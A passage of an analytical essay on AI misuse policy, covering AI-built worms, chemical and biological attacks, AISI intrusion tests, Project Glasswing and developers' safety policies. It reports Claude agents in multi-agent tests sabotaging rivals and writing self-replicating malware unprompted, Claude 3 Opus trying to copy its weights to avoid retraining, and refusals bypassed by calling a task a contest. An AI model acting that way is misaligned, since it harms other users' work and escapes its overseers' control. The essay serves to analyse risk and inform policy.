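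Zhou and Freeman acknowledge most of this. They call their result an upper bound and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even if small models do match it, a worm would have to break into real devices and run its model fast enough on slow chips.

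Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on the cheap computer that controls his lights and told it which three devices it could use. It tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist. This was one evening's test of a very small model, but it illustrates the tradeoff a worm's author faces, because the models that run on the most devices also make the most mistakes.

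### Malware that nobody asked for

In all of these tests, somebody told the AI to spread. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) described a test in which agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, wrote malware without any such instruction.

In each test, the researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared computer and asked each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, no agent had information that the others existed. The tasks were harmless, but only one version could replace the original program. The researchers ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

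Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. The agents locked each other out of their accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's. Anthropic calls some of the resulting code self-replicating malware.

The more recent models usually agreed to a truce. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in one, and agents in some runs apologized, cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. But more capable models weren't always more restrained, because Mythos models often locked out the other agents before agreeing to a truce.

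None of the examples Anthropic gives spread beyond the test computers, and they are much less dangerous than the worm built by Guan and colleagues, which could break into computers it had never seen. But the agents had ordinary tasks and no malicious user, and Anthropic based the test on behavior it had seen in real use. Bostrom's argument about the few people who would destroy civilization depends on somebody wanting to do harm. If harm can also begin when two companies' agents interfere with each other, there are more possible sources of harm than a count of malicious people would include.

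An AI system might also copy itself to avoid being shut down or changed. The evidence that current systems would do this is mixed. Air and colleagues note that AISI's measure of self-replication ability rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. In other experiments, models tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under particular pressures. For instance, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 percent of trials after researchers trained it on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests.

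Developers have nevertheless given self-replication less weight in their safety policies. OpenAI moved it to a category that doesn't delay a release, and Anthropic's 2026 policy no longer lists it among the capabilities that trigger a certain level of safeguards. Both changes are hard to justify from the test results, because scores have mostly risen.

### Where refusals cannot reach

Companies have the most control over harm that starts by accident on their own servers. Anthropic can monitor what Claude does, cut off its access if necessary, and train it to stop and ask a person when its instructions conflict with another agent's.

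None of these controls affects a worm that carries an open-weight model or runs one on its victims' computers. The worm never sends requests to a commercial model, so it would spread just as well if commercial models refused every harmful request. Guan and colleagues therefore call AI companies' controls "structurally irrelevant" to halting it.

Open-weight models can refuse too, but their refusals are easy to get around. In the first round of the Palisade tests, the larger Qwen model refused 77 of 124 times. It often accepted the same task when the researchers described the task as a contest or a safety test. Anyone with the weights can also train the refusals away.

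Refusals by commercial models could still make it harder for an amateur to write the software that guides a worm. Developers could also withhold the weights of their next model, which might make a real difference because most of the experimental worm's failed attempts came from coding mistakes that a better model would make less often. But nobody can withdraw the 2025 model the worm used, which was already good enough for it to infect most of a badly defended network.

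The case for preventing adaptive worms is strong in principle, because one patch won't stop them and there may be no off switch. But denying access is especially difficult here, so much of the protection has to come from hardening systems and responding to attacks. Companies can use AI to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, divide their networks into separate parts, and watch for the heavy GPU use and large file transfers that a model copying itself produces.

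They would also have to recover differently, because copies of the experimental worm can reinfect a computer after somebody has cleaned it. A company that restores its computers one at a time while copies are still running elsewhere on its network could lose them all again, even if its backups are perfect.

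## Attacks whose harm stays bounded

Most misuse of AI, such as committing fraud, making fake sexual images or hacking a single company, doesn't spread from victim to victim. The disputed claim is that society can leave the capabilities behind these attacks available and rely on hardening and response. This approach works fairly well for fraud, but less well for poisons, which can kill before help arrives, and for attacks that need so few resources that one person can launch thousands.

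### Sarin and anthrax

Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people, and 6,226 people reported injuries to the police, according to *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*. Most of the injuries were mild. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 54 people with severe injuries and 980 with moderate ones.

Sarin also reached people who had never been in the subway, because victims carried it into hospitals on their clothes. At one hospital that treated 639 patients, 110 staff members felt its effects, according to the review *Gaps in Prehospital Care for Patients Exposed to a Chemical Attack*. That is about one new victim for every six patients, or an R of 0.17. Because sarin can't reproduce, there is less of it each time it passes from one person to the next, and the harm soon ends.

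A bounded attack harms a limited number of people, but doctors don't get more time to treat them. Byers argues that antidotes in a national stockpile are useless to someone who needs them within minutes. He also wants every hospital to prepare, because victims flee the scene and choose where to seek care.

Japan missed a chance to learn from one bounded attack before the next, as supporters of mitigation expect people to do. In June 1994 Aum used sarin in Matsumoto, killing 8 people and injuring about 660. The police at first suspected an innocent local man, and Aum attacked Tokyo less than nine months later.

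The response to the 2001 US anthrax letters went better. Someone mailed anthrax spores to news companies and two senators in September and October. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) reports 22 cases and 5 deaths. About 32,000 people started taking antibiotics as a precaution, and officials advised some 10,300 to complete a 60-day course. Investigators found no further cases at the sites where exposed people had started treatment.

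Doctors had days to act. Investigators could date the exposure of six postal workers who had inhaled anthrax spores, and all six fell ill four to six days later. But people could get antibiotics in time only if somebody knew they were in danger. Staff in one senator's office opened a letter on October 15, recognized the threat and got antibiotics quickly, and none of them fell ill. Nobody had realized that unopened letters could harm the postal workers who handled them, and two of those workers in the Washington area died.

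The letters also contaminated other mail. A 94-year-old woman in Connecticut died of anthrax. Investigators found no spores in her home, but they found some on an envelope delivered four miles away, which had gone through a sorting machine 15 seconds after one of the letters to the senators. The affected postal centers handled 85 million pieces of mail after the October letters, but monitoring of the surrounding areas found no more cases.

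*Evaluation of the Efficacy of Methyl Bromide* gives an estimate of $320 million for cleaning up after the attack, or about $64 million per letter if there were five. One mail center stayed closed for more than three years, according to *HEPA/Vaccine Plan for Indoor Anthrax Remediation* (Wein, Liu and Leighton, 2005).

Anthrax is an infectious disease, but people don't catch it from each other, as Maine's health agency explains in *Anthrax*. (Doctors have reported rare exceptions involving skin infections.) Biological attacks can therefore cause either spreading or bounded harm. An argument based only on spread would justify withholding AI help with a contagious virus but not with anthrax, which would be hard to defend. The better reason to restrict help with anthrax is that the harm could be severe. A large attack could kill far more than five people, and Wein and colleagues warn that it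 could close part of a city for years.

### Toxins, fake images and phishing

In 2023, Anderljung and Hazell examined three kinds of misuse that don't spread from victim to victim and favored some restriction on AI for each.

Anderljung and Hazell's case for restriction is strongest for toxins. In 2021 two researchers used a drug-discovery program on an old laptop to look for poisons, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000. It predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that companies keep such programs on their own servers and block the most toxic results for everyone except approved researchers. They reason that the harm could be severe and that there are too many possible targets to protect. The Tokyo attack supports this reasoning, since antidotes would have had to be in the right place within minutes. But they think controls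 on chemicals probably matter even more.

They are more doubtful about filters on image generators. A filter might refuse a request for a swimmer doing the breast stroke, yet allow one for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid that looks like blood. They would rather have developers put invisible marks in AI images, so that social media platforms can detect the images and label or remove them. They make an exception for programs designed to undress people in photographs, which have so little legitimate use that society loses almost nothing by banning them.

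A fake sexual image can spread around the world, but the person it depicts remains its main victim. The harm is bounded in that sense, though it may be permanent because nobody can find and delete every copy.

Phishing is the hardest of the three to prevent by restricting AI, because a fraudulent email can look just like an ordinary marketing email. It is also hard to tell whether an AI wrote it. Anderljung and Hazell cite a detector from OpenAI that caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. If an AI wrote 100 of 1,000 emails, the detector would flag 26 of those and 81 written by people, so about three-quarters of its warnings would be wrong.

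Mitigation also has its best record against fraud. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies didn't invest in blocking it. American law generally limits a cardholder's losses from credit card fraud to $50, which gives banks a reason to stop it. These defenses work whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

Institutions can also learn from small attacks. In 2019 a Harvard student used an early language model to send 1,001 fake public comments to a consultation on health insurance in Idaho. Officials took the comments seriously until he told them they were fake. The federal government later added tests to its comment site to keep out automated submissions.

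In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues tested phishing emails on 101 people and found that 54 percent clicked on links in fully AI-written messages, the same share as for messages written by human experts. That year, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with fake versions of his colleagues. Losses reported to the FBI from all internet crime rose from $12.5 billion in 2023 to $16.6 billion in 2024, although nobody knows how much of the increase came from AI.

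Since May 2025 it has also been a federal crime in the United States to publish sexual images of real people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and platforms must now remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. For many victims this response will come too late, because other people can save and repost an image within minutes.

Fraud fits the disputed claim best. Losses are large, but banks can often refund the money, and a company can require a second person to confirm any large payment by calling a known number. Toxins fit the claim worst, even though they don't spread.

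### The December 2026 network test

Hardening a company's network should also limit the damage from intruders, as long as the defenses improve as fast as the attackers do. In December 2026 AISI published a test of how well hardening works, using Zero Energy, a simulated network for a fictional company doing sensitive research. AISI's researchers had spent five months building the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

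AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models took control of the Zero Energy test network in every completed run, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, it did not contain a deliberate way in. The table combines figures from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

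| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. In April, AISI had reported the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Models went from beating that network to beating a well-defended one in less than eight months.

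The conditions favored the attackers. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was responding to the attack. The network was also small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, so it was unlike most companies' networks.

The lack of defenders matters most, because defenders may catch intruders before they get through every layer, as in Lohn's model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported that the model was almost no better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection, with both succeeding in about half of the firm's tests. An alert security team might therefore have caught the models that broke into Zero Energy.

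The two evaluations also differ on how much hardening still helps. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could endanger real systems but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular and AISI may disagree partly over what counts as hardened. Whichever is right, a network that was safe from the best AI models in the spring may no longer be safe by winter.

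Most real break-ins don't require advanced techniques. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Companies could stop many attacks like these with precautions that experts have recommended for years.

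### Many cheap attacks

A bounded attack can do only limited damage, but attackers can repeat it. Physical attacks are slow to repeat because each one requires new materials and people willing to take the risk. Killing 15 percent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation, would take about 90 million attacks as deadly as the one in Tokyo.

Digital attacks are much easier to repeat. At $168 per attempt, an attacker with $1 million could target almost 6,000 companies. If only one attempt in 100 succeeded, the attacker would get into about 60. Real attacks could cost more because people watch real networks, or less because many networks have worse defenses than Zero Energy.

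Attackers have already begun to use AI in this way. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploit no new weaknesses.

That should make hardening easier, because defenders already know what to fix, but they have a great deal to fix. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head as saying that some companies now repair hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

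Infrastructure operators are especially slow to patch. A waterworks or power plant often can't install a patch until its next planned shutdown, because a faulty patch could stop the machinery. If a plant installs patches every six months, a new flaw stays open for an average of three months after its patch comes out. After the Zero Energy test, the NCSC told organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Many plants can reduce their internet exposure much more easily than they can patch that quickly.

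In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of buying "tech on the cheap". *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in an earlier AISI test, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries. This result gives the warning some support, despite Halstead and Righetti's doubts about attacks on power grids.

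### One flaw in many places

Repeated attacks are easier to survive if they succeed at different times. Suppose that each of 1,000 power companies has a 1 percent chance per year of a serious break-in. If the risks are independent, about ten companies will have one in a typical year, and there is practically no chance that 50 or more will. Now suppose instead that all 1,000 use the same control software, and that attackers have a 1 percent chance per year of finding a flaw that lets them break into every company. The average is still ten break-ins a year, but on average one year in 100 has 1,000 break-ins and the rest have none.

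Shared flaws can therefore cause the same kind of rare, enormous loss as a worm, without anything spreading. In 2023 the criminal group Clop used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data from more than 2,000 organizations. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate, more than ten times as many as NotPetya infected. Airlines canceled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, but most of the computers were working again within days or weeks. An attacker who controlled such an update could have destroyed data instead of causing a temporary crash.

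Variety can prevent this kind of disaster, although it makes everyday defense harder. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) describes American infrastructure as too complex, varied and numerous to defend well everywhere. But the same variety makes one flaw unlikely to disable all of it.

### Failures that cascade

A bounded attack can also do damage far from its target if other things depend on what it breaks. In August 2003, several power lines failed in Ohio. Their load shifted to other lines, which overloaded and shut down too, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. This was an accident, but an attack on the right lines could start a similar cascade.

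Cascades make it harder to tell bounded harm from self-propagating harm. One failed power line can cause another to fail, and the reproduction number can describe that process fairly well. But unlike a virus, which can travel anywhere people do, the cascade can't spread beyond the lines connected to the grid.

A cascade can also start with people's decisions. In May 2021 criminals used a stolen password to attack the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline for several days as a precaution. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran dry.

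Banks are similarly vulnerable because each withdrawal gives other customers more reason to withdraw. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed the next morning. A cyberattack that froze a bank's payments might start the same kind of panic, though no attack caused this one. The US government contained the 2023 panic within days by guaranteeing deposits, so a prepared government can have time to stop even a fast cascade.

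None of these events came close to Bostrom's threshold. Lohn notes that many people consider the effects of cyberattacks so far small and reversible. The greater danger is many attacks at once, perhaps during a war. After a local disaster, repair crews and spare parts come from elsewhere, but they can't if other places need them too. Large electrical transformers can take more than a year to replace, so destroying many at the same time would do much more lasting harm than destroying the same number over a decade.

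This weakens the claim that bounded harm can always be left to mitigation. An AI capability that let many people attack power grids might justify temporary restrictions even if no attack could copy itself. But governments could also reduce the danger by storing spare transformers, keeping manual controls and making sure vital services don't all depend on one supplier.

### False information

False information is the opposite kind of borderline case. It spreads from person to person, and its R can be far above 1 when a story is popular, but it usually does limited harm to each person who believes it.

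The harm can still be severe. In 2017 and 2018 false rumors about child kidnappers spread through India on the messaging service WhatsApp, and mobs killed more than 20 people. WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to. In 2020 it introduced a stricter limit for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and said that forwarding of those messages fell by 70 percent. The limits slowed the spread without requiring WhatsApp to decide which messages were true or to prevent anyone from writing them.

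People disagree about how much AI adds to the problem. Before the 2024 US election, many feared that AI fakes would mislead voters. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute later found no evidence that AI-made falsehoods had measurably changed the result, although they lacked the data to rule it out. Newer models may be more persuasive, and people could gradually stop trusting real evidence, a harm that a study of a single election would not detect.

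Anderljung and Hazell point out that a propaganda campaign needs accounts that look real as well as convincing text. Platforms could check users' identities or charge a small fee, but that would burden people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. They also suggest slowing the spread of divisive posts, labeling AI content and adding fact checks. These measures seem more promising than withholding language models from everyone, since people can invent rumors without AI. False information is therefore a harm that spreads but doesn't, on present evidence, require denying access to AI.

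### Do pandemics get too much attention?

Developers who concentrate on harms that spread may neglect weapons whose harm doesn't. Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* that this is already happening. They say that AI safety work focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a virus, and that some companies publish tests of whether their models could help start a pandemic but no such tests for chemical or explosive attacks.

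They argue that a test for one danger is a poor substitute for a test of the others, because making a chemical weapon involves different steps from making a virus. They also warn that someone who asks an AI about chemicals or explosives today may be preparing for a biological attack later. This is plausible because Aum sought biological weapons as well as sarin.

The usual reply is that pandemics deserve priority because they could be so much worse. Suppose AI caused one more attack as deadly as Tokyo's every year, adding 13 expected deaths a year. A pandemic that would kill 10 million people, with a one in 10,000 chance of happening each year, would add 1,000. On these invented numbers, preventing the pandemic would be far more valuable, even though the chemical attack is 10,000 times as likely.

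That is a good reason to spend more on preventing pandemics, but not to skip the other tests. A developer that already employs experts to test its model's knowledge of viruses can hire a few more to test its knowledge of chemical weapons, at a tiny fraction of the cost of training the model. Some developers consider both, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The case for restrictions is weaker for ordinary explosives. Instructions have been available for decades, so an AI model's refusal withholds less from an attacker, and controls on ingredients probably do more to prevent attacks. But that depends on how much a model adds to what is already public, which developers can find out only by testing the model.

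## Whether access can be denied well enough to matter

Most opponents of denial accept that preventing an engineered pandemic would be better than fighting one, but they doubt that AI companies can deny access effectively, because users find ways around refusals, thieves may steal a model's weights, and a competitor may release an equally capable model with no restrictions. No system will stop everybody, so the value of denial depends on how much good an imperfect system can do.

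### What a leaky barrier achieves

Suppose 100,000 people could attempt an attack with AI's help, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in a given year. The table shows what happens as denial reduces the number of attackers.

| Capable attackers | Successes expected per year | Chance of at least one in a year | Average wait for the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% | 4 days |
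| 10,000 | 10 | Almost 100% | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 1 year |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 10 years |

The damage from a bounded harm depends on how many attacks succeed. If one attacker in 1,000 succeeds each year and each success kills ten people, cutting the number of attackers from 100,000 to 10,000 lowers expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 100. Each further tenfold cut in attackers lowers the remaining expected deaths by 90%.

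For a spreading harm, the first success may cause the whole catastrophe, so the expected damage depends on the chance of at least one success. Suppose the first success starts a pandemic that kills 10 million people, and later successes add nothing. Cutting the number of attackers from 100,000 to 10,000 would then avert only about 450 expected deaths in the year, half as many as the same cut averts for the bounded harm. Cutting it further to 1,000 would avert 3.7 million, and cutting it from 1,000 to 100 would avert another 5.4 million.

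When a harm can spread on its own, keeping all attackers from getting access is much more valuable, but keeping out only some of them can be less effective. A barrier that stops 90 percent of attackers could therefore work very well against fraud and be nearly useless against a pandemic weapon.

This is a problem only if there are many capable attackers. If there were 100, a leaky barrier that stopped 90 of them would lower the yearly chance of a pandemic from 10 percent to 1 percent and remove nine-tenths of the expected damage. No terrorist is known to have started a pandemic, so the expected number of successes today is presumably well below one a year. Leaky denial would work well if AI adds a few capable attackers, but it would work badly if AI adds the tens of thousands that Esvelt feared.

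Even when there are many attackers, each tenfold cut in the rate of successful attacks makes the average wait for the first one ten times as long. Extending the wait from one year to ten might give people time to refit buildings with better ventilation, but extending it from four days to five weeks would hardly help.

Temporary denial also works differently for the two kinds of harm. If a company keeps a capability from criminals for six months, it prevents six months of fraud, and the criminals probably won't make up the lost time later. If a capability is almost certain to cause a pandemic once it gets out, denying access for six months only postpones the pandemic, unless defenders use the time to prepare.

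The calculation treats all attackers as equally skilled, but real barriers mostly stop the least skilled. Suppose 99,000 novices each have a 0.01 percent chance of success per year, and 1,000 experts each have a 1 percent chance. Each group would succeed about ten times a year. A barrier that stopped every novice and no experts would remove 99 percent of the attackers but only about half of the successes.

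If refusals work only on amateurs, that matters less for destructive worms, because most of the people willing to release one lack the skill to build it. Such refusals would still stop many of the people most likely to release one.

### What forecasters expected from two policies

In the first wave of their survey on computer worms, Halstead and Righetti asked about two ways to release a model that could help moderately skilled hackers write elite exploits. Respondents compared each policy with publishing the model's weights without safeguards.

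- **Safeguarded proprietary models.** People can use the model only through the company's servers. The company trains it to refuse requests for exploits, fixes jailbreaks (tricks that get around refusals), and protects the weights well enough to stop most individual hackers.
- **A four-month head start.** Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three groups of vetted security researchers get an unrestricted version, while the public gets a safeguarded one. After four months, the developer publishes the weights without safeguards.

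The median expert and the median superforecaster thought either policy would reduce the risk of a worm causing more than $10 billion in damage. But respondents disagreed widely about the size of the reduction, and some expected a very small one.

Respondents generally thought safeguards would mainly stop less skilled attackers. A company can look for suspicious patterns in how people use its model, but a malicious hacker's requests may look the same as a legitimate researcher's. Many respondents also worried that a sophisticated group could steal a model's weights, remove the safeguards and sell exploits to others.

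In the question about proprietary models, respondents had to assume that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than the best ones from August 2024, so attackers who met a refusal had no good alternative. This assumption made the policy look better than it would be in practice, since the experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues ran on an open-weight model from 2025. The scenario was more realistic about the safeguards, which it assumed five testers couldn't find a general way around in a week but ten could in two months.

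Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough, since defenders have so many systems to protect and flaws to fix. Some thought the eventual release would cancel much of the benefit.

Halstead and Righetti don't claim to know which policy is best, since that depends partly on the offense-defense balance. The survey is also weak evidence because it had so few respondents, all of whom answered before Mythos.

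### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried a version of the head start in April 2026. In Project Glasswing, it gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could fix important software before attackers had a similar model.

The partners quickly found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published in May. While testing Mythos, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

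Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Most of the reports were recent, so the company expected many more patches soon.

By November, Anthropic's public ledger still listed few fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. Anthropic counted 37,966 possible flaws, but the ledger listed only 7,349 of them. Garrity found that 5,276 of those were real and distinct, and that maintainers had fixed 217 of these, or about 4 percent. Since his previous analysis in September, Anthropic had added 4,613 findings to the ledger but marked only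 15 more as fixed.

The ledger leaves out much of what companies fixed in their own software. Mozilla's 271 fixes alone exceed the ledger's total of 217. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes much of that speed to the companies fixing their own code. Having staff who can write and install a patch may therefore matter more than having the best model.

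Poor-quality reports have also caused trouble. By May, outside security firms had checked most of a sample of 1,752 apparently serious flaws, and about 91 percent of those were real. But Anthropic can't check everything by hand, so it has since sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for all of them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, analyzed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities.

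In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) criticized Anthropic for not publishing the details behind its figures and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, withholding Mythos kept less from attackers than Anthropic believed. But attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and Mythos was far better at this than the previous Claude model.

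In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. This supports the view of survey respondents who thought four months would be too short. The project did let some large companies fix serious flaws before attackers could find them with a similar model, but nobody knows how many attacks this prevented.

Anthropic has since made the arrangement broader and more permanent. In June it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organizations, as it announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it merged Glasswing with a program for vetted security professionals, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The combined program has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's ordinary models block most cybersecurity work,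 but qualified professionals can use versions with fewer restrictions.

This is close to the targeted restriction that Anderljung and Hazell recommend, because it hinders defenders less without giving everyone the same access. But a small water company or a volunteer programmer may never apply for access.

### How long denial lasts

A company can no longer deny attackers a capability once they can download an open-weight model that has it. Halstead and Righetti cite a 2025 estimate that open-weight models were about six months behind the best proprietary ones. Kapoor and Narayanan more recently estimated the gap at a few months at most, and Uren thought it had already closed in cybersecurity.

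The size of the gap depends on the task and on which proprietary model is used for comparison. In self-replication tests by Air and colleagues, a small open-weight model did as well as GPT-5.4 but far worse than Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker who needs only a moderately good model may not have to wait at all for an open-weight one, while an attacker who needs the best may have to wait months.

The cost of matching an older model also falls quickly, which is why Toner expects only a temporary adaptation buffer. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 2 to 6 each year, and that a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.9 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that the cost falls by a factor of about 3 to 17 each year.

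Regulators therefore can't rely for long on rules that cover only models trained with enormous amounts of computing power, since models trained with less will soon have the same dangerous abilities. Halstead and Righetti conclude that a developer deciding whether a capability needs safeguards should mainly consider the harm it could do in the first six to 12 months, because after that attackers can switch to another model.

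This is sensible advice for a single company, but the gap also depends on companies' own decisions. Open-weight models catch up because their developers choose to publish them. If those developers withheld the weights of their most dangerous models, other companies' restrictions would stay effective for longer. Developers in several countries would have to agree to this, and a single developer that published anyway could undo the agreement's effect.

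Companies can delay a model's release to improve its restrictions. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei said the company could wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. Stronger safeguards should reduce misuse of the new model, but the delay can't stop a competitor from releasing a similar one first.

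### How current rules sort threats

The largest AI companies have safety policies that define which capabilities are dangerous enough to need special protection. These policies were a foundation for SB 53, a 2025 California law, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The law requires large developers to publish such a policy and follow it.

The table compares SB 53 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

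| Policy or law | How severe the harm must be | Does it cover cyberattacks? | Is spread a criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | For new chemical or biological weapons, at least comparable to Covid | No | No |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe scale", with no figure | Yes | No |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Yes, if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight | No |

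All four rely on severity, not on whether the harm can pass from one victim to another. But a high enough severity threshold can have a similar effect. Covid's official death toll is more than 7 million. It would take about 540,000 attacks as deadly as the one on the Tokyo subway to kill that many people, so almost no chemical weapon could meet Anthropic's standard for new weapons, but a contagious pathogen could.

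Anthropic has a separate threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It applies when a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". This threshold doesn't mention Covid, so a bounded weapon could meet it more easily.

OpenAI also gives priority to severe harms that people would feel immediately or could not feasibly remedy. A fast pandemic would qualify, but so would a nerve agent that kills before help arrives.

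SB 53 has by far the lowest threshold. The Tokyo attack would probably have met it, since it killed 13 people and severely injured 54. The 2001 anthrax letters would not have, because they infected only 22 people and the cleanup cost hundreds of millions of dollars, below the law's $1 billion limit. The law can miss cheap, repeatable attacks because its threshold applies to each incident separately. If criminals used an AI model to steal $1 million from each of 10,000 companies, the total would be $10 billion, but no single theft would come near the limit.

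Anthropic's original 2023 policy came closest to a test for spread, with a threshold for AI systems that could replicate and adapt on their own. In 2024 the company reduced this to a checkpoint that led to more testing, saying that these abilities didn't require stronger safeguards at the levels it had first considered. Even the original threshold was about AI systems that copy themselves, so it didn't distinguish a virus from a poison.

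Severity is a better test than spread for deciding whether to restrict a capability, as anthrax and the milder computer worms illustrate. But once a developer decides to restrict one, the harm's ability to spread should affect how many attackers the developer can tolerate getting past its safeguards.

Anthropic instead bases its standards on whether a weapon is known or new. It recommends that safeguards against known weapons hold up against individuals and fairly small teams, and that safeguards against new weapons also stop well-funded groups. A known contagious virus and a known nerve agent therefore get the same standard. But if many people were trying to use these weapons, stopping 90 percent of them could save many lives with the nerve agent and very few with the virus, because the virus could still spread widely from a single release.

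### Why the companies differ on cyberattacks

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have committed to reducing catastrophic cyber risks, according to Halstead and Righetti. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks and no explanation for the omission.

One likely explanation is that the companies count different kinds of harm. OpenAI includes economic damage, and a worst-case worm could cost on the order of $100 billion, fairly close to its threshold. Anthropic's policy is about existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and no past cyberattack has come near that.

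Defenders also need the same abilities as attackers. The 2024 version of Anthropic's policy listed cyber operations for further investigation and suggested that different users might get different levels of access. The company now varies access this way, so it restricts hacking in practice even though its main safety policy doesn't require it to.

The omission still means that the policy doesn't require Anthropic to cover hacking in the risk reports it promises to publish every three to six months. The company could also relax its restrictions on hacking without changing the policy. It says it addresses the requirements of SB 53, which does cover some cyberattacks, in separate documents.

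A larger weakness of the companies' policies is that each binds only the company that wrote it. If attackers can choose among five equally capable models, strict safeguards on four of them will stop only those who don't try the fifth.

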